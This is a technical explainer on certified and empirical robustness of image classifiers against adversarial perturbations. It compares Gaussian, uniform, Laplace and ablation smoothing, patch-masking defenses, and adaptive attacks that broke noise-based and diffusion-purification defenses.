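They also trained classifiers to detect a slightly open mouth in photographs of faces, which depends on a small part of the picture. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and an L-infinity radius of 0.004, about one brightness step, the mask raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3%. At $\sigma = 1.0$ and twice that radius, the mask raised it from 21.3% to 49.3%.

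The gains were small on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5% at a radius of 0.001 and from 21.7% to 23.1% at a radius of 0.005 (1.3 brightness steps). Objects often fill much of an ImageNet photograph, so a mask probably has less to remove. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds instead of 12.

### Discarding unreliable noisy copies

Discarding the noisy copies on which the network is unsure can also raise the vote share. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then give false certificates. If a system discards 90% of the copies and one label wins 90% of the rest, the system reports a 90% share for that label. But the Gaussian proof applies to the label's share of all the noisy copies, which is only 9%.

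In one example with a single input value and $\sigma = 1$, the system keeps a noisy copy only if the network is more than 90% confident. At the input −0.1, the winning label gets 57.6% of the votes from the kept copies, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using each label's share of all the copies gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The usual formula stays valid if the kept copies form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it, but the copies kept by a confidence filter may not form such a region.

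Khilji and colleagues also extend the kind of composition rule that Lyu and colleagues rely on to longer chains of noisy steps, in which an attacker's influence on each step may depend on the earlier ones. Their certificates are for L2 distances, so converting them to L-infinity guarantees still requires dividing by $\sqrt{d}$.

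## Which noise protects against changes to a few pixels or a patch?

Turning one colour pixel from black to white changes three values from 0 to 1, which gives an L2 length of √3 ≈ 1.73. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives almost the same length, 1.74. Certifying robustness to one fully changed pixel with Gaussian noise is therefore about as hard as certifying robustness to changes of up to 8/255 in every value.

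A change to $r$ colour pixels has an $\ell_2$ length of at most $\sqrt{3r}$. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used this bound to convert Cohen and colleagues' certificates into numbers of pixels. With the best of five noise levels for each pixel count, the Gaussian vote certified 11.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 22.6% of ImageNet images against one changed pixel, and none against five. The zero on ImageNet comes from the sampling cap, because five pixels need a radius of 3.87 and the cap at $\sigma = 1.0$ is 3.81. Newer base classifiers do better. For example, the 29% that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified at radius 3.0 also holds against three changed pixels.

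Gaussian noise protects poorly against changes to a few pixels or a patch because it leaves them visible. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a full change to one value is four times the noise's standard deviation, so the attacker's pixel stands out in every noisy copy. Removing most of the pixels from each copy works better, because then most copies don't contain the attacker's pixel. Before turning to that method, we check whether a different kind of added noise would be enough.

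### Noise that certifies the sum of the changes

In 2019 Lee and colleagues derived a guarantee for Cao and Gong's defense, which takes a vote among a classifier's predictions on copies of the input with uniform noise added. The guarantee covers perturbations with a small enough L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels.

Suppose each value gets noise drawn uniformly between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and an attacker shifts value $i$ by $v_i$. The ranges of the noisy value before and after the shift overlap by a fraction $1 - |v_i|/(2\lambda)$. The overlap for the whole image is the product of these fractions, which is never less than $1 - \|v\|_1/(2\lambda)$. The attacker can therefore change at most a share $\|v\|_1/(2\lambda)$ of the votes, and a label with share $p$ keeps its majority as long as

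$$\|v\|_1 < 2\lambda\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is consistent with uniform noise failing against L-infinity changes, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an L1 size of about 96.

Laplace noise, whose density falls off as $e^{-|z|/b}$, also certifies robustness to L1 perturbations. A shift by $v$ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\|v\|_1/b}$. The share of votes against the winner, $1-p$, can grow by at most that factor, so it stays below one half as long as $\|v\|_1 < b\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$. PixelDP already allowed Laplace noise.

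With the noise scaled to a standard deviation of 0.25 in each case, the certified L1 radii are:

| Winning share of the votes | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is fairly close, and Laplace noise does when the vote is nearly unanimous. The uniform radius cannot exceed $\lambda$, which is 0.43 here.

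Neither uniform nor Laplace noise helps much against a few fully changed pixels. Turning one colour pixel from black to white has an L1 size of 3, so uniform noise would need a $\lambda$ above 3, on values that run from 0 to 1. If the top class gets 99% of the votes, certifying against that change would take Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.08, or Gaussian noise with 0.74. The L1 certificates suit an attacker who can make only a limited total amount of change, however it is divided among the pixels.

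### How random ablation works

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide pixels instead of adding noise to them. Their method, random ablation, has three steps:

1. Choose $k$ of the image's $d$ pixels at random and hide all the others.
2. Classify what remains with a network trained on images ablated in the same way.
3. Repeat this for thousands of random choices and return the most frequent label.

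Suppose an attacker has changed $r$ pixels. If a copy keeps none of them, it is identical to the copy that the same choice of pixels would give from the clean image, so the network must return the same label. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the kept pixels, and $\binom{d-r}{k}$ of them avoid every attacked pixel. The chance that a copy contains at least one attacked pixel is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

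In the worst case, the attacker controls the label of every copy that contains an attacked pixel. The top label then loses a share $\Delta$ of the votes, so it is certain to keep its majority if it started with more than $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$.

If each copy of an image from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, keeps 45 of the 784 pixels, a single attacked pixel appears in 5.7% of the copies, and at least one of eight attacked pixels appears in 38%. The top label therefore needs about 88% of the votes to be safe against any change to eight pixels. With 12 attacked pixels, at least one appears in 51% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the label is safe.

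The formula does not depend on how much each pixel changes, so the guarantee is the same whatever values the attacker gives the eight pixels.

Choosing $k$ involves the same trade-off as choosing the level of Gaussian noise. Copies with more pixels are easier to classify but more likely to include an attacked pixel. The table combines Levine and Feizi's MNIST results with the share of votes the formula requires for eight pixels. The median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified.

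| Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Votes needed for 8 pixels | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | 55% | none |
| 20 | 90.3% | 69% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.7% | 88% | 8 pixels |
| 60 | 97.8% | 97% | 7 pixels |
| 100 | 98.8% | impossible | 4 pixels |

The guarantee disappears if the attacker may change every pixel, even by one brightness step out of 255, because then $r = d$, every copy contains attacked pixels, and $\Delta = 1$. Gaussian noise handles that change well on a CIFAR-10 image, so the two methods fail on opposite kinds of perturbation.

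### Hiding a pixel and scrambling it

Lee and colleagues (2019) also used discrete noise to certify robustness to a limited number of changed values. Their method keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random different value, so the network can't tell which values are real. Levine and Feizi's random ablation lets the network tell which pixels are hidden by giving them a code that no real pixel has. It encodes each brightness value $s$ as the pair $(s, 1-s)$ and a hidden pixel as $(0, 0)$.

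Levine and Feizi estimated how much this difference matters for an ImageNet-sized image, which has 150,528 values. Certifying against one changed value takes 59.6% of the votes when discrete noise keeps 10% of the values or when ablation keeps 9.6%. At these settings, if every pixel value is equally likely, an ablated copy carries 116,168 bits of information about the original image, while a copy scrambled by discrete noise carries about 50,590. Pixel values in real photographs are far from equally likely, so the ratio is only illustrative, but it agrees with the measured results.

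Levine and Feizi report that ablation has a median certificate of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for discrete noise. If anything, the ImageNet comparison understates ablation's advantage, because Lee and colleagues counted the three colour values of a pixel separately. Their median image was certified against a change to one colour value of one pixel, while ablation covers all three values of 16 pixels.

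The certificates also vary widely between images, which the median of 16 doesn't show. At $k = 1{,}000$, the ablated classifier labelled only 61% of the ImageNet test images correctly, against about 76% for the same kind of network without a defense. Among the images it got right, the median certificate was 33 pixels, and the formula allows at most 34 at that setting. For most of these images, then, the vote was nearly unanimous and $k$ limited the certificate.

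Jia and colleagues proved that this certificate is tight. If nothing is known about the base classifier except its vote shares, no method can certify more pixels for the most frequent label. They also estimated the shares with less statistical slack, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at one changed pixel from 70.4% to 74.6%. Their comparison of the methods on 500 images from each dataset gives these certified accuracies:

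| Changed pixels | CIFAR-10: Gaussian | Discrete | Ablation | ImageNet: Gaussian | Discrete | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 18.8% | 74.6% | 22.6% | 33.8% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 69.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 61.8% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 63.6% | 0% | 7.0% | 60.8% |

Jia and colleagues chose the best noise setting for each cell in the Gaussian and discrete columns, but used one setting per dataset for ablation. Ablation's lead is larger than any plausible gain from tuning.

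### How ablation fared against an attack

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, which uses queries but no gradients to look for the fewest pixels that change a model's answer. The numbers for the other models come from the 2019 work that introduced the attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Median number of pixels the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained against L-infinity changes | 98.8% | 4 |
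| Undefended network | 99.1% | 9 |
| Best earlier defense | 99.0% | 22 |
| Random ablation, 45 pixels kept | 96.7% | 31 |

The network adversarially trained against dense changes was easier to fool with sparse changes than the undefended network. Tests that use only an L-infinity budget would not reveal this.

The 31-pixel figure needs more caution than the certificate of 8 because it comes from one attack on 275 images and is an upper limit on how many pixels an attacker needs. Levine and Feizi avoided gradient attacks because the ablated vote has no usable gradient, and they judged that adapting one would prevent a direct comparison with other defenses. An attacker who averaged gradients over many ablated copies might need fewer pixels. The strongest possible attack on this classifier would need a median of between 9 and 31 pixels.

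### Certifying pixel counts without random sampling

Random ablation estimates its vote shares from thousands of copies of the image, which is slow and leaves a small chance of a false certificate. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) removes the randomness by dividing the pixels into fixed, non-overlapping groups. It trains a separate small network on each group and has the networks vote. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so attacking it can change at most one vote.

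Changing one pixel changes at most one network's vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. The answer is therefore certified against changes to as many pixels as half the lead. On CIFAR-10, the defense used 115 networks, each seeing about nine pixels spread regularly across the image. If 70 networks choose "ship" and 44 choose "truck", the lead is 26 and no change to 13 pixels can overturn the answer.

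Hammoudeh and Lowd added a run-off, in which every network chooses between the two leading labels. This raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. Jia and colleagues' version of random ablation reached 10 on both. Part of the gain over ablation came from accepting lower accuracy. The MNIST classifier with a median of 12 had a clean accuracy of 87.2%, against 93.1% for ablation. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned their method to a median of 10, it was more accurate than ablation by three points on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7 milliseconds, against 5.4 seconds for ablation. The guarantee also holds if an attacker changes the same pixels in the training images, because each pixel still reaches only one network.

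*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) replaces voting with a classifier that stores a set of labelled boxes, each of which gives an allowed range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most one. If the nearest box is 40 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 68 away, an attacker must alter at least 14 pixels to change the answer.

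This classifier reached a median certificate of 13 pixels on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, it reached 22, compared with 16 for random ablation. Older methods certified more images against very few changed pixels. Pal and colleagues did not test more complex datasets, and they describe learning good boxes on harder ones as the main limitation. The classifier's success on simple images shows that a sparse certificate does not require noise or a vote.

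### When the attacked pixels form a patch

All of these certificates apply to an attacker who can choose pixels anywhere in the image. A sticker on a road sign instead changes adjacent pixels. Researchers model it as a patch, usually a square of fixed size that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with anything. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes an attack that cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0% with a square covering about 2% of the image.

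A patch of 5 by 5 pixels is also a change to 25 pixels, so random ablation covers it in principle. The guarantee is weak because scattered pixels are likely to hit the patch somewhere. If each copy keeps a compact region instead, most positions of the region miss the patch completely. A square block $s$ pixels wide touches an $m$ by $m$ patch in $(m+s-1)^2$ of its possible positions, and a column $s$ pixels wide touches it in $m+s-1$ positions. On a CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels wide, the difference is large:

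| What each copy keeps | Pixels kept | Copies that touch a 5 by 5 patch | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 scattered pixels | 25 | 46.5% | 96.5% |
| One block, 5 by 5 | 25 | 7.9% | 57.9% |
| One column, 4 pixels wide | 128 | 25% | 75% |

A column keeps five times as many pixels as the block and still needs far fewer votes than scattered pixels. Levine and Feizi found that columns gave the best certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they were only slightly better than blocks on CIFAR-10.

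A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 possible columns, while there are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to keep 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. The defender can therefore classify every column and count the votes exactly, which explains the "(de)randomized" in the paper's title. A 5 by 5 patch can affect 8 of the 32 votes when columns are four pixels wide, so a lead of 16 votes is enough for a certificate, or 17 if ties go to the rival label. Counting exactly instead of sampling raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 57.4%.

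Exact counting also made it easy to let the network abstain on a column or vote for several labels at once. Many columns of an MNIST image are completely black, and a network that must pick a digit for them casts wrong votes. Allowing abstention raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%.

On the CIFAR-10 test set, the method certified 57.6% of images against any 5 by 5 patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. The best earlier certified defense, which tracks the range of possible values through every layer of the network, certified 30.3%, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. On ImageNet, column smoothing certified 13.9% of images against a 42 by 42 patch, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%.

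In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison on CIFAR-10, the advantage of column smoothing depended on the shape of the patch. Against a 5 by 5 square, column smoothing certified 57.7% of images, while random ablation certified 28.2% with the original analysis and 36.4% with Jia and colleagues' version. Across all rectangles of 24 pixels, the certified accuracy of column smoothing ranged from 0% to 72.7%. A patch one pixel high and 24 wide overlaps 27 of the 32 column bands, so no certificate is possible, while a patch 24 high and one wide overlaps four. Hammoudeh and Lowd's own method certified 41.6% for every shape because it doesn't use the positions of the pixels.

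Hiding columns gives no guarantee against dense changes either. Levine and Feizi attacked column smoothing on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget and found it somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### Masking the patch instead of most of the image

Column smoothing lowers clean accuracy because it discards nearly all of the image so that most votes miss the patch. Better networks have recovered part of the loss. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), three defenses showed that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles, work better for certification than convolutional networks.

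PatchCleanser, published in 2022, does the reverse of column smoothing. It hides a small area at a time and keeps the rest, using a set of masks chosen so that at least one of them completely covers any possible patch. Suppose the network gives a clean image the right label under every pair of masks. An attacker then adds a patch, and the defense works as follows:

1. It classifies the image under each single mask. If all the answers agree, they must be right, because one of the masks covers the patch.
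2. If some answer disagrees with the others, it adds every second mask to that masked image and classifies each result.
3. If all of these answers match the disagreeing one, it returns that label.

A first mask that covers the patch passes the last test, because adding a second mask gives the same image as masking the clean image twice. A first mask that misses the patch can produce a wrong label, but that label fails the test because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label.

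On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). The table compares it with other defenses at the same patch size. Their figures come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), except the one for the original column smoothing, which comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

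| Defense on ImageNet | Approach | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing (2020) | keeps one column | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| S-ViT (2022) | smoothing with a vision transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViP (2022) | smoothing with a vision transformer | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser (2022) | hides a small area | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE (2024) | hides a small area, with less computation | 81.4% | 53.4% |
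| MRCert (2026) | hides up to four small areas | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Lyu, Lin and colleagues report 75.5% for their method, which applies a single round of masks and covers every possible patch six times. That figure is not comparable with the others, because their theorems prove that the masks cover the patch but not that the vote then recovers the right label. When the masked copies disagree, the method looks for a label with exactly six votes and otherwise returns the majority label. If just one extra copy gets the right label despite the patch, that label has seven votes, and the method may return the attacker's label instead.

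MRCert certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE because it solves a harder problem, certifying images that may already contain a patch, as they may in deployment. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual masking certificate can never be issued for an image whose patch fools the network, because the certificate requires every masked prediction to match the unmasked one, and covering the patch changes the prediction. Smoothing defenses can certify such images because they require only a large enough lead in the votes.

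MRCert adds more masks so that it can certify an image that already has one patch against the addition or removal of another. In a test on 500 ImageNet images with 32 by 32 patches, it correctly labelled and certified 24.8% of the patched images that fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE certified none of them, but it labelled more images correctly overall (62.2%, compared with 49.0% for MRCert).

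### Which noise certifies which change

In the table, $p$ is the winning label's share of the votes, and the remaining votes all go to one other label. The table omits the masking defenses and the two sparse methods without sampling because they use no noise.

| Noise | Change it certifies | Condition for a certificate | Changes it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, level $\sigma$ | L2 length | length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | full changes to several pixels; changes to every pixel of a large image |
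| Uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ | L1 size | sum below $2\lambda(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$ | changes to every pixel; full changes to whole pixels |
| Laplace, scale $b$ | L1 size | sum below $b\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$ | the same as for uniform noise |
| Discrete (random replacement of values) | L0, counted in values | for one value, $p$ above 59.6% when 10% of values survive | changes to every pixel |
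| Random ablation, $k$ pixels kept | L0, counted in pixels | $p$ above $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$ | changes to every pixel; large patches |
| Block or column ablation | one patch of known size and shape | $p$ above $\tfrac{1}{2}$ plus the share of positions that touch the patch | scattered pixels; changes to every pixel; for columns, wide flat patches |

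## Why did so many noise defenses look strong and then fail?

Most noise defenses have no certificate, so the evidence for them is robust accuracy under some attack. A defense can raise that accuracy by moving the decision boundary away from the input, or by making the attack search badly without moving the adversarial examples. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. Many of those defenses, including several that relied on randomness, had only made the attack search badly.

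### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this effect gradient obfuscation. A standard attack follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails if the gradient is missing, wrong or erratic. They found three ways a defense can cause this.

Shattered gradients occur when a defense includes a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

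Stochastic gradients occur when the defense draws random numbers. The attacker computes a gradient for one draw, but the model then uses another.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the defense runs a long chain of computations, such as many passes through a network that cleans the image. The gradient of the whole chain is the product of the gradients of its steps. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

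Athalye and colleagues built an attack for each problem. For shattered gradients, they run the defense normally but replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient, a method they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a filter $g$ returns an image close to its input, the simplest approximation is to treat the filter as doing nothing and use the classifier's gradient at $g(x)$. For long computations, they either use BPDA or search only among images that the defense leaves unchanged. For random defenses, they use expectation over transformation (EOT).

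They tested these attacks on all nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against a full-knowledge attacker without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, within the threat model that each paper had chosen. For four of them, these are the accuracies before and after:

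| Defense | What it does | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each value into zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Xie and colleagues' defense from the first section | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

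Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons, fell to 0% accuracy. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. A detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs fell to 5%, though its designers had not intended it as a defense. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with one that a generative model could have produced, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

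The two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push either below its reported accuracy. Adding thermometer encoding, an obfuscating defense, to adversarial training appeared to give 80% accuracy, but the new attack cut this to 30%, worse than the roughly 50% of adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the combined network on examples from a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

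### Averaging over the noise

Xie and colleagues' defense has 12,528 possible outcomes. Let $t_i(x)$ be the image after outcome $i$. The defended model's average output is

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(t_i(x)), \qquad N = 12{,}528$$

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(t_i(x)), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t\,[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t\,[\nabla f(t(x))]$$

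The second form also covers Gaussian noise, where an integral replaces the sum. The step is valid because the attacker's changes to $x$ do not affect which noise the defense draws.

The attacker does not need all 12,528 gradients, because the average over a random sample estimates the average over all of them. With $m$ draws per step, the PGD update from the first section becomes

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f(t_j(x^k)), y)\right)\right)$$

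Suppose the attacker makes four draws, and the gradients for two of the image's values are:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value | +0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Second value | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

With a step size of 2/255, the attack raises the first value by two brightness steps and lowers the second by two. It then clips both to the budget, makes four new draws and repeats. If the attacker had used only the second draw, both values would have moved the wrong way.

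The number of draws needed depends on how noisy the gradients are. If a value's true gradient is 0.2 and draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 74%, 30 draws to 86% and 100 draws to 98%.

Xie and colleagues attacked their own defense using a small, fixed set of random patterns, and the model kept 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. Their attack drew new patterns at each step and cut accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten tries.

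That strict count protects the defender from another error. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a defense that cleans images with a random process, points out that a random defense with averaged outputs is a fixed classifier whose output one can only estimate. An attacker who averages too few draws may find an image that fools the average of those draws but not the true average. *Stochastic Security* puts the usual number at 10 to 30 draws and argues that the attacker must use enough before declaring success.

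### Ordinary attacks were often enough

After 2018, researchers generally assumed that a random defense defeats ordinary attacks and that only averaging can break it. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested this by repeating earlier attacks without averaging. They changed only the attack's settings, using smaller steps against three of the defenses and many more steps against two of those.

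| Defense | Gradients per image, with averaging | Success rate | Gradients per image, without averaging | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues' noise test | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

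The plain attack needed 150 times fewer gradients against random resizing and padding, but no fewer against the noise test. Only four of the five defenses are random. The fifth, k-winners-take-all, makes the loss surface jagged by keeping the largest activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero.

Gao and colleagues also built a simple defense that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. They attacked it on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 50 gradients per image. They tried 50 PGD steps with one random rotation per step, and 10 steps with five random rotations per step. Both attacks succeeded on 100% of images, and on 99.0% when they had to produce a specific wrong label.

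The plain attack works because PGD already averages over its steps. In the example above, a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, but fifty small steps with one draw each move the value in the right direction overall about 84% of the time. The wrong moves mostly cancel, provided the steps are small enough that the gradient stays roughly the same along the way.

Averaging gradients over several noise draws helps the attacker when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier at $\sigma = 0.5$, using 1,000 gradients per image and aiming for a specific wrong label. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. Most of the published defenses had far less randomness, so an attack without averaging was enough.

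This finding weakens the case for these defenses more than the original breaks did. Those breaks showed that an attacker who averaged over the noise could beat the defenses, but the defenses still seemed to make attacks harder for everyone else. That apparent protection came from the original tests, which used too few attack steps or steps that were too large.

### Why training for the noise removes the protection

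With strong noise, the defender also has to train the network on noisy images until it tolerates them, and Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. If a model gives the same answer with the noise as without it, attacking the defended model is the same as attacking the undefended one.

They prove a version of this for a classifier whose input is a single number. Inputs from the two classes follow normal distributions with means +1 and −1 and standard deviation 1. The best classifier returns the sign of the input. An attacker can move the input by up to $\epsilon$ towards the wrong side.

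The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean of 1 represents the distortion that real defenses add to images along with randomness. At first the classifier takes the sign of the noisy input. Training then teaches it to subtract 1 first. When the defender takes a majority vote over many draws, the noise averages out and the vote returns the sign of the original input, as if there were no defense.

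Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, their formulas give:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, untrained classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, trained classifier | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
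| Noise, trained classifier, vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column rises when noise is added and falls back as the classifier learns to tolerate it. Their theorem proves that, in this setting, the defense gives steadily less protection as the classifier becomes more tolerant. The middle column shows that the noise never increases the number of inputs the classifier gets right under attack, which their measure does not reveal. The noise increases the surviving share only because the classifier already gets more inputs wrong without any attack.

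Their experiments on images show the same pattern. They tested up to six transformations from BaRT, a 2019 defense that applies up to 25 random transformations to each image, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise at $\sigma$ of 0.3 or more, forcing a specific wrong label was nearly impossible before training, because the network could hardly classify the noisy images. It was much easier after training.

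### How a certificate fits with this proof

In randomized smoothing, training on noisy images raises the vote shares and so enlarges the certified radius. This need not conflict with the result from Gao and colleagues, because they compare a classifier with and without its defense, while a certificate describes only the voted classifier.

In the one-number example, the vote returns the sign of the input, so it adds no robustness. The certificate for each input is exactly its distance from zero, and the classifier gets 69.1% of inputs right with a radius of at least 0.5, the same as its accuracy under attack. Smoothing therefore certifies the robustness that the classifier already had. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues also describe randomized smoothing as a tool for certifying the inherent robustness of a decision. They found no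 evidence that other random pre-processing defenses work against a full-knowledge attacker.

Smoothing may still make a neural network more robust despite the proof, because a vote can move a curved boundary and training on noise changes the underlying network. The smoothed ImageNet classifier resisted the attack on about 60% of images at 8/255, although the sampling cap rules out any certificate for a budget that large. Some of that resistance may be real and some may come from running the attack for too few steps, but the experiment does not separate the two.

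### BaRT and diffusion purification

After 2018, designers responded with more complicated randomness. BaRT applies randomly chosen transformations in a random order, with random settings for each. It went unbroken for three years, until Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner broke it with an elaborate adaptive attack. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of that time went into engineering the attack, since the parts of BaRT they tested gave little protection once the network had learned to tolerate them.

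DiffPure (2022) was a more serious candidate. It adds moderate Gaussian noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model over dozens of small steps, before an ordinary classifier labels the result. The designers hoped the noise would overwhelm the perturbation and the diffusion model would restore a clean image. Unlike Carlini and colleagues' one-step denoising system from the same year, DiffPure has no certified guarantee of robustness.

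*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts that DiffPure's designers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The best purification defenses without diffusion models reached about 65%. DiffPure's designers had tried to attack it properly, using averaging and gradients through the whole cleaning process. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

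*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with an approximate gradient. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the gradient through that shorter chain fits in memory. This approximation guided the attack much better. On 512 images, with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, it lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under the adjoint method.

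Other purification defenses had relied on BPDA as their strongest test. Lee and Kim's attacks through the defense itself lowered all of their scores:

| Defense | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with gradients through the defense |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

GDMP and ADP also clean images with diffusion models, while DISCO uses a different kind of network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why tests with BPDA overstated their strength. BPDA's shortcut of treating the cleaning step as if it did nothing works for blurring and JPEG compression, which return an image close to the original. Diffusion models make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the shortcut gives the wrong gradient. The same analysis found that purification seldom restores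 the original image and mostly weakens the perturbation by smoothing it into a consistent direction.

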